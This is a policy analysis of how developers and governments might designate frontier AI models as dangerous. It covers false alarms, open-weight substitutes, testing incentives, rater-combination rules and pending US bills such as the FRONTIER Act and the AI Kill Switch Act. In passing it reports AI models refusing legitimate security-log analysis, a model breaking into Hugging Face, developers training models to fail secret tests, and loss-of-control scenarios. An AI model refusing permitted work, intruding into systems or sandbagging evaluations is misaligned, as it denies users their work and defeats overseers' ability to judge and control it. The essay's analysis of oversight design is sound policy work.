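Hugging Face is again the documented case. Its staff wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 records of the intruder's actions, which meant submitting real attack commands to a model. They tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work" (Fortune, 2026). They then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

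The safeguards caused little delay because a good substitute was available. A small company without the hardware to run that substitute might have been unable to continue. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards. It isn't clear evidence of over-designation either, because filters on a model that really is dangerous would have blocked the same work.

Needless restrictions could also slow medicine. Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge using general-purpose language models almost as much as specialized tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. They use the general models to read literature, write and code. A filter on dangerous biology would leave most of that work unaffected, but withdrawing the model would interrupt all of it. Nobody appears to have measured a treatment delay caused by either.

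### Users who leave for less guarded models

When Fable went offline in June 2026, companies hurried to replace it, sometimes with cheaper Chinese models, according to Axios. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* gives figures from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch between hundreds of models. In the last week of June, its customers used Chinese models to process 25 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. This was more than twice as many as at the end of May, and 78% more than with American models.

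The shutdown can't explain all of this. Fortune (2026) reported that the four most popular models on OpenRouter were already Chinese in the week before 16 June, and Fable had gone offline only on the 12th. GLM-5.2 also came out in mid-June, and according to KrASIA it costs about a twentieth as much per token as Anthropic's latest models. By August, well after Fable's return, Chinese models had more than 60% of the traffic and American ones about 30%. Fortune (2026) attributed their popularity with American firms to price and performance. Some customers may have stayed away for fear of another shutdown, but we can't tell how many from traffic figures.

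Most of these customers were writing software or doing other harmless work, so their move didn't make anyone less safe. The worry is that the alternatives will often help people who want to do harm. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks on offensive hacking or on biology with possible military uses.

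How much a would-be attacker loses by switching from a closed model to an open one depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's overall score. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a score for hacking alone.

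| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Time behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (best overall) | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (best American) | 177 days |

The gap seems wider for hacking than for general ability, although the comparison is rough because the tests differ. Raschka counts only publicly available models, so the gap to the companies' best private models is probably larger.

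A designation that covers only closed models therefore keeps a hacking ability from attackers for about six months. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organizations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep such abilities from people who would misuse them. But six months can be valuable if defenders use it, so the debate isn't entirely moot. The short delay lowers *U* for closed models because it limits how much harm a designation can prevent, and it lowers *V* because legitimate users who lose access have a better substitute.

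### Safety research and false alarms

A designation that stops a company from publishing weights can also hinder safety research. Some studies require examining a model's internals, and AISI says part of its own work depends on access to weights. A company could reduce this harm by giving the weights to selected researchers, but it would then choose who studies its model.

Warnings may lose their force if the predicted harm doesn't arrive. Lambert collected April statements about Mythos that seemed exaggerated by autumn, including one by the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of the model. But Lambert's own experience suggests that people can also dismiss a warning too soon, since Black October began within weeks of the original argument. Nobody seems to have measured whether people take AI companies' warnings less seriously after a false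 alarm.

Anyone who follows the cost rule will raise false alarms. If a hundred models each have a 1.1% chance of being dangerous, the rule designates all of them, and on average about 99 turn out to be harmless. An outsider who sees only the results might conclude the designator is incompetent. The designator could protect its credibility by publishing its estimate, "about a 1% chance", instead of simply calling each model dangerous.

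### Tests that a developer would rather not run

A rule that restricts models after a bad test result gives developers a reason not to look for one. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that companies design their evaluations to confirm that a product is ready to launch, not to find as many failures as possible.

A developer's incentive to test a model for danger depends on how much it would lose by designating the model dangerous. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the developer would lose 5 units if it missed the danger. If it neither tests nor designates the model, its expected loss is 0.5. An accurate test would let it designate the model only if the danger was real. If designation means adding filters, at a loss of 1, the expected loss with the test is 0.1, so the developer should want to know. If designation means withdrawing the model, at a loss of 10, the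 expected loss with the test is 1, so the developer does better by not finding out.

In general, a developer is better off not knowing whether its model is dangerous when it would lose more from designation than from its own share of the harm. Society almost always gains from the test. If the total harm is 100, society's expected loss is 10 if nobody tests the model and at most about 1 if somebody does. Harsher consequences for dangerous models could therefore mean that fewer are discovered, unless someone makes the developer test.

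Precautionary designation removes much of this incentive, because an untested model then counts as dangerous. The developer in the example would lose 10 for certain if it didn't test, compared with an expected loss of 1 if it did. But it would still gain from a weak test likely to clear the model. Koessler and colleagues warn that limits on estimated risk have a similar problem, because a company can exploit the uncertainty in an estimate to get the answer it wants. One of their suggestions is to have separate assessors estimate the risk at each stage of a possible attack. An assessor who judges only one stage would find it harder to bring the total risk estimate below a limit.

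It is unclear how often developers avoid tests. Anthropic left some basic techniques out of its early evaluations, but haste or inexperience could explain that. OpenAI tested Astra for several days in August 2026 and then restricted its own work because of the results, so the prospect of restrictions doesn't always deter companies from testing. A decision not to run a test would leave little trace. Researchers could look for avoidance indirectly, by comparing how much effort companies put into testing abilities that would trigger burdensome restrictions with how much they put into testing other abilities.

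### Whether catastrophic stakes justify any number of false alarms

If *U* is large enough, the cost rule seems to justify designating almost anything. With *U* at a million and *V* at 1, a one-in-a-million chance of danger would be enough. People who fear that AI could kill millions, or everyone, can argue that false alarms are trivial in comparison and that authorities should always designate when in doubt.

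This argument is right that a small chance of a catastrophe can matter more than a likely inconvenience, which is why "probably harmless" isn't a good enough reason to leave a model alone. But it wrongly assumes that the severity of the harm settles the question regardless of its likelihood. Koessler and colleagues say that ignoring likelihood can make capability thresholds too strict.

Other industries with catastrophic risks set a level of risk they accept. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation standard under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators call a plant's risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Planes and power plants can meet these very strict limits, and engineers have decades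 of data to show that they do, whereas AI developers have little data from past accidents.

That lack of data makes a one-in-a-million threshold unworkable for AI. Existing capability evaluations couldn't justify a risk estimate that low, so every capable model would stay designated whatever the tests found. The designation would then no longer distinguish more dangerous models from less dangerous ones, and developers would gain nothing by testing.

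False alarms can also do catastrophic harm. If a needless designation keeps a model from people who would have used it to stop a serious cyberattack or an epidemic, *V* includes part of that damage. If designation carries a 1% chance of letting through an attack as harmful as the danger designation is meant to prevent, *V* is at least 1% of *U*, and the line can't fall below about 1% however large *U* becomes. The two harms may well be less evenly matched than that, but someone has to compare the risks before concluding that designation is the safe choice.

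The argument from catastrophic stakes is more convincing when designation imposes only a light or brief burden. Extra security around the weights barely affects legitimate users, and a month's delay before publishing them does little harm compared with an irreversible mistake. A small chance of disaster can justify those measures, but it is a much weaker reason to withdraw a model that hospitals and security teams already depend on, especially if attackers can download something nearly as good.

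## Ways to divide the decision between developers and authorities

A developer and an authority can both rate the same model, and the rule for combining their ratings affects how many dangerous models are missed and how many harmless ones are flagged. Suppose each rater misses 30% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If either can designate a model as dangerous on its own, a dangerous model is missed only when both raters miss it, which happens 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). But false flags rise to 19%, because both raters must clear a harmless model. If both must agree to designate a model as dangerous, false flags fall to 1% and misses rise to 51%.

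Real raters are rarely independent. An agency may run the same public benchmarks as the developer or rely on the developer's data. Suppose both raters use a test on which 20% of dangerous models do badly, so both miss those models, and each rater separately misses an eighth of the rest. Each still misses 30% overall. Suppose also that a fault in the shared test causes half of each rater's false flags.

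| Rule | Missed, independent raters | Wrongly flagged, independent raters | Missed, shared test | Wrongly flagged, shared test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater decides | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Either may designate | 9% | 19% | 21% | 15% |
| Both must agree | 51% | 1% | 39% | 5% |

A second rater who can designate projects as dangerous catches less than a third of the dangerous projects the developer misses if both use the same test, compared with more than two-thirds if they use different tests. An authority therefore contributes more by designing its own tests than by repeating the developer's.

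If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, letting either of two independent raters designate a model as dangerous would catch 21 more of them than using a single rater, but would also flag 81 more harmless ones. This is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is more than about four times as bad as needlessly designating a harmless one. That is more likely when designation leads to tighter security than when it leads to the withdrawal of a popular model, so it makes sense to let either the developer or the authority trigger light measures, but to require agreement, or proof in court, for heavy ones.

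### Who moves first and who has to prove the case

An authority that re-rates every model and can override the developer in both directions is effectively the only rater. The final error rates are its own, and the developer's rating helps only as evidence. If the authority can only add models to the dangerous class, a model counts as dangerous when either party rates it so (the "either" rule). If it can only excuse models the developer has designated, a model counts as dangerous only when both do (the "both" rule).

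The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose tests can't settle which of 100 models are dangerous, and ten of them are. If developers must prove safety, all 100 count as dangerous, including 90 that aren't. If the authority must prove danger, it classifies none as dangerous and misses the ten. Better tests would leave fewer models in doubt, and whoever has the burden of proof has more reason to pay for those tests.

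Review deadlines can implicitly shift the burden between developers and authorities, depending on what happens when an authority doesn't respond in time. An American company can generally export sensitive encryption products if the Commerce Department hasn't objected within 30 days, so an overworked office lets more through. If products were instead blocked until the office approved them, an overworked office would in effect treat too many as dangerous.

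| Arrangement | Error it reduces | Error it invites | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer rates, authority may add models | Under-designation | Over-designation, including for political reasons | Access to models, separate tests, stated reasons, a quick appeal |
| Presumption of danger, developer may rebut | Under-designation of models that meet the criterion | Over-designation of doubtful cases | Staff to read rebuttals, a deadline for answering them |
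| Compulsory outside audit | Under-designation through bias or carelessness | Under-designation by lenient auditors | Unredacted records, rules on who picks and pays the auditor |
| Random re-rating of models declared safe | Under-designation | Over-designation by developers who fear penalties | A better test than the developer's, penalties for false statements |
| Published criterion, secret test | Under-designation of models that developers trained to beat the test | Either error, if the tester makes a mistake nobody can see | An outside reviewer with security clearance, a right to a retest |

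An authority that only adds models to the dangerous category can concentrate on the worrying ones, so it needs fewer staff than one that rates every model. But it has to find out which models are worrying. The government learned of the weakness in Anthropic's Fable from Amazon, and its order gave no basis that Anthropic could contest. Authorities can instead presume that a model is dangerous if it meets a set criterion, as Europe does for models above its compute threshold. This solves the problem of finding models by making developers report them, but it misses dangerous models that don't meet the criterion.

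Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Auditors examine the developer's reasoning as well as its conclusion, but a developer that chooses its own auditor can avoid strict ones. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors at random, even if the developer still paid them.

Random re-rating catches few mistakes directly. Suppose a developer clears 30 dangerous models and 810 harmless ones, and a reviewer with the error rates above re-rates a random quarter of them. The reviewer will find about five of the dangerous models and wrongly flag about 20 harmless ones. Re-rating is mainly useful for measuring how often developers err and for deterring lying. A developer that knowingly clears a dangerous model has a 17.5% chance of getting caught, so the penalty has to be nearly six times the developer's gain to deter this. Applying that penalty to honest mistakes would push developers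 to designate any model they were unsure about. Re-rating some designated models too would reveal this, and a regulator could order developers to lift restrictions they can't justify.

Authorities can publish the criterion for danger and keep the test itself secret, much as a school publishes a syllabus but not the exam questions. A developer that knows the exact questions can train its model to fail them while leaving the dangerous ability intact. If it knows only the criterion, its surest way to stay below it is to make the model less dangerous. The White House has kept both parts of its review framework secret. In September 2026 more than 25 organizations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked it to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports their argument that secrecy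 entrenches the biggest AI companies, which got a preview of the framework. Publishing the criterion would answer much of this complaint without helping anyone cheat on the test.

### What experts preferred in 2024

In the expert survey by Schuett and colleagues, participants generally opposed leaving thresholds to companies alone or governments alone, which is evidence for dividing the decision. Participants also wanted outsiders to be able to verify thresholds and governments to be able to enforce them, and most thought a company that exceeds a threshold should say so publicly.

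Fewer than half of the 379 people invited to the survey took part, and fewer than 130 answered the question about who should set thresholds. More than two-thirds of the invitations went to a network of experts that advises the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, and these experts may be unusually supportive of shared decisions. The survey also included no direct question about whether thresholds are appropriate. It ended in October 2024, before the government had ordered any AI model off the market, and some participants might now trust governments or companies less.

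### The proposals in Washington

Congress had passed none of the main federal proposals by early December 2026. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so their sponsors will probably have to introduce them again.

| Proposal | Who rates the model | What the government could do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Developer, with audits twice a year | License the auditors and evaluate models | Discussion draft from June; developed into the FRONTIER Act |
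| FRONTIER Act, July version | Developer, with licensed verifiers checking the largest companies | Restrict a model for 45 or 90 days at a time | In House committees; one sponsor has since revised it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, in an emergency | Order a shutdown | Introduced in July |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's disclosure plan | Not its subject | See how developers use AI to build new models | Published in October; an advocacy group's proposal |
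| Center for American Progress's plan | Left to Congress | Restrict a model temporarily, subject to court review | A think tank's recommendation |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Block a release | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Refuse approval for a release | Senate bill |

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would have made CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, permanent in law and authorized $100 million a year for three years, according to ArcaMax. That is ten times what Congress approved in January to expand CAISI. At $400,000 per tester, the money would have paid for 250 testers a year if none of it went to the centre's other work, and Congress would still have had to appropriate it.

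The draft would also have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labor unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

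### The FRONTIER Act's verifiers

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, which the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes as part of the same framework. Developers would still make the first decision about whether their models are dangerous. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a large developer to identify its own risk thresholds, assess its models against them and publish its own framework, which must meet minimum requirements set by a new Commerce Department official. An outside auditor would check every year whether the developer had followed its framework.

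The largest companies, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough, which is a harder question than the auditor's. Under the bill, precautions are good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test resembles the cost rule for designation, but the bill doesn't say how to weigh a likely medical advance against a small chance of mass death, so two competent verifiers could disagree.

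Under the bill, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless it had warned the company and recommended a sufficient fix. Raising needless alarms isn't a listed ground for losing a licence, so verifiers could become too strict. But the company hires the verifier and may prefer a lenient one. The bill bars verifiers that aren't independent of the AI industry, and Congress's audit office would report on that independence every year. Fathom, which supports the bill, argues that competition among licensed verifiers will let their methods keep up with the technology. But verifiers could also compete by being lenient, and they might not risk losing their licences until after a serious failure.

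The bill has the same weakness as California's law because it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce official could raise that threshold to drop harmless models over time, but could not lower it to add efficient models that already fall below it. The bill's spending test still leaves out some companies that sell little, because a developer must also have more than $50 million in revenue over three years before it has to publish a framework.

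### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a proposal under which a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary, who could then restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would last 45 days. A final order would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for ending it. The company could ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have the burden of proof, and then go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

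These rules would have put Anthropic in a much stronger position to respond when the government restricted Fable in June, but they wouldn't necessarily have prevented the shutdown. The controls lasted 18 days and a provisional order can last 45, so the controls could have ended before the government had to make a full written finding. A hearing would need to take place within days to matter in a case that short.

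According to the summary, the emergency power is the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still use export controls by citing a different reason, such as foreign access. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and court review for any attempt to restrict a model, under any legal power, and suggests letting Congress overturn restrictions. Its proposal would leave fewer ways around the safeguards, but a congressional vote on one company's product could easily become a vote for or against that company.

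The think tank says officials could abuse a secret process, for example by naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election, but leaving out the Democratic National Committee. Court review of restrictions wouldn't catch this, because the harm comes from giving access. The rules for choosing partners therefore need to be public as well.

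The July bill would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in the areas it covers. It went to House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation responded with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). In September, OpenAI endorsed the idea of compulsory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Trahan has since revised the bill and dropped the limits on state law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte is not formally attached to the new version, though the two are still talking.

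Anthropic has circulated a rival draft. It would let the government block a model only if there is a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Companies could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are today. Anthropic calls its proposals sensible. A demanding test for blocking models would protect against another order like the one in June, but Anthropic received that order and has an interest in making another one difficult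 to issue.

### Shutdown powers and disclosure

The AI Kill Switch Act would base government intervention on how a model behaves, rather than on what it could do. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could step in during a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model carries out a risky action that its developer did not intend (Rozen, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026).

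This trigger avoids arguments over borderline test scores, but it works only after something has gone wrong, and a shutdown can't stop copies that have already been downloaded. The trigger could also be too broad, since an AI agent that deletes a customer's files by mistake has arguably taken a risky, unintended action. In *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, Charles (2026) objects that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". Requiring evidence of serious harm and a quick hearing would reduce that risk.

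The disclosure plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation would give officials information rather than a new power to designate projects as dangerous. Companies would have to reveal how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Outsiders most need this information to judge thresholds for automated research, as METR's study of Anthropic showed. Someone would still have to set the threshold and decide whether a company had crossed it. Companies may also resist disclosure because the details could help competitors, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence.

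### Giving the government the first decision

Two newer bills would move more of the decision to the government. Under the bipartisan SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model but leave the testing to independent organizations.

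SAFE would give the government the best access, and its evaluators wouldn't depend on the companies for work. It would also need the most staff, and an evaluator who spends years inside one company may come to share its assumptions, as some FAA staff did with Boeing. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If AI keeps improving at twice its earlier pace, companies will make as much progress in that time as they used to make in three years.

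*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the government also write the criterion. Several agencies would jointly set hazard levels for AI, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biology laboratories, and publish them within six months. A common scale would replace the different definitions of a dangerous biological capability that four companies now use. But the levels would be only as reliable as the tests they depend on, and a mistake in a shared scale would affect every company at once.

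Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, without waiting for Congress, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An audit could start sooner this way than under any of the bills, but its value will depend on what the auditors can see and whether anyone has to act on their findings.

### Free speech and the limits of licensing

A law that makes developers get permission before a release could conflict with the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that block speech in advance, known as prior restraints. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people create with it, but not its weights. They expect courts to accept a licensing system for releases if it has proper procedures. The government would find it much harder to defend making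 AI research secret, because it would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

The law on whether software counts as speech is unsettled. In the 1990s a researcher named Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. A district court agreed that the rules restricted speech, but the case never reached the Supreme Court. A developer that publishes a model's weights alongside a scientific paper could make a similar argument, and a court might not separate the weights from the paper as neatly as Mark and Scher do.

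The MONITOR Act seems more vulnerable to this challenge than the FRONTIER Act, because it would require approval for every covered release, even of harmless models. A time-limited order against one model, with stated reasons and quick access to a judge, restricts less speech and gives a court more to examine.

Mark and Scher also think Congress would have to pass a new law before agencies could license models, since courts expect Congress to clearly authorize decisions this important. They warn that ordinary rule-making may be too slow for AI. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write its main rules and companies at least a year to publish their first frameworks. Its sponsors could shorten the wait by writing the first criteria into the law, but Congress would then have to get them right or let officials tighten or loosen them.
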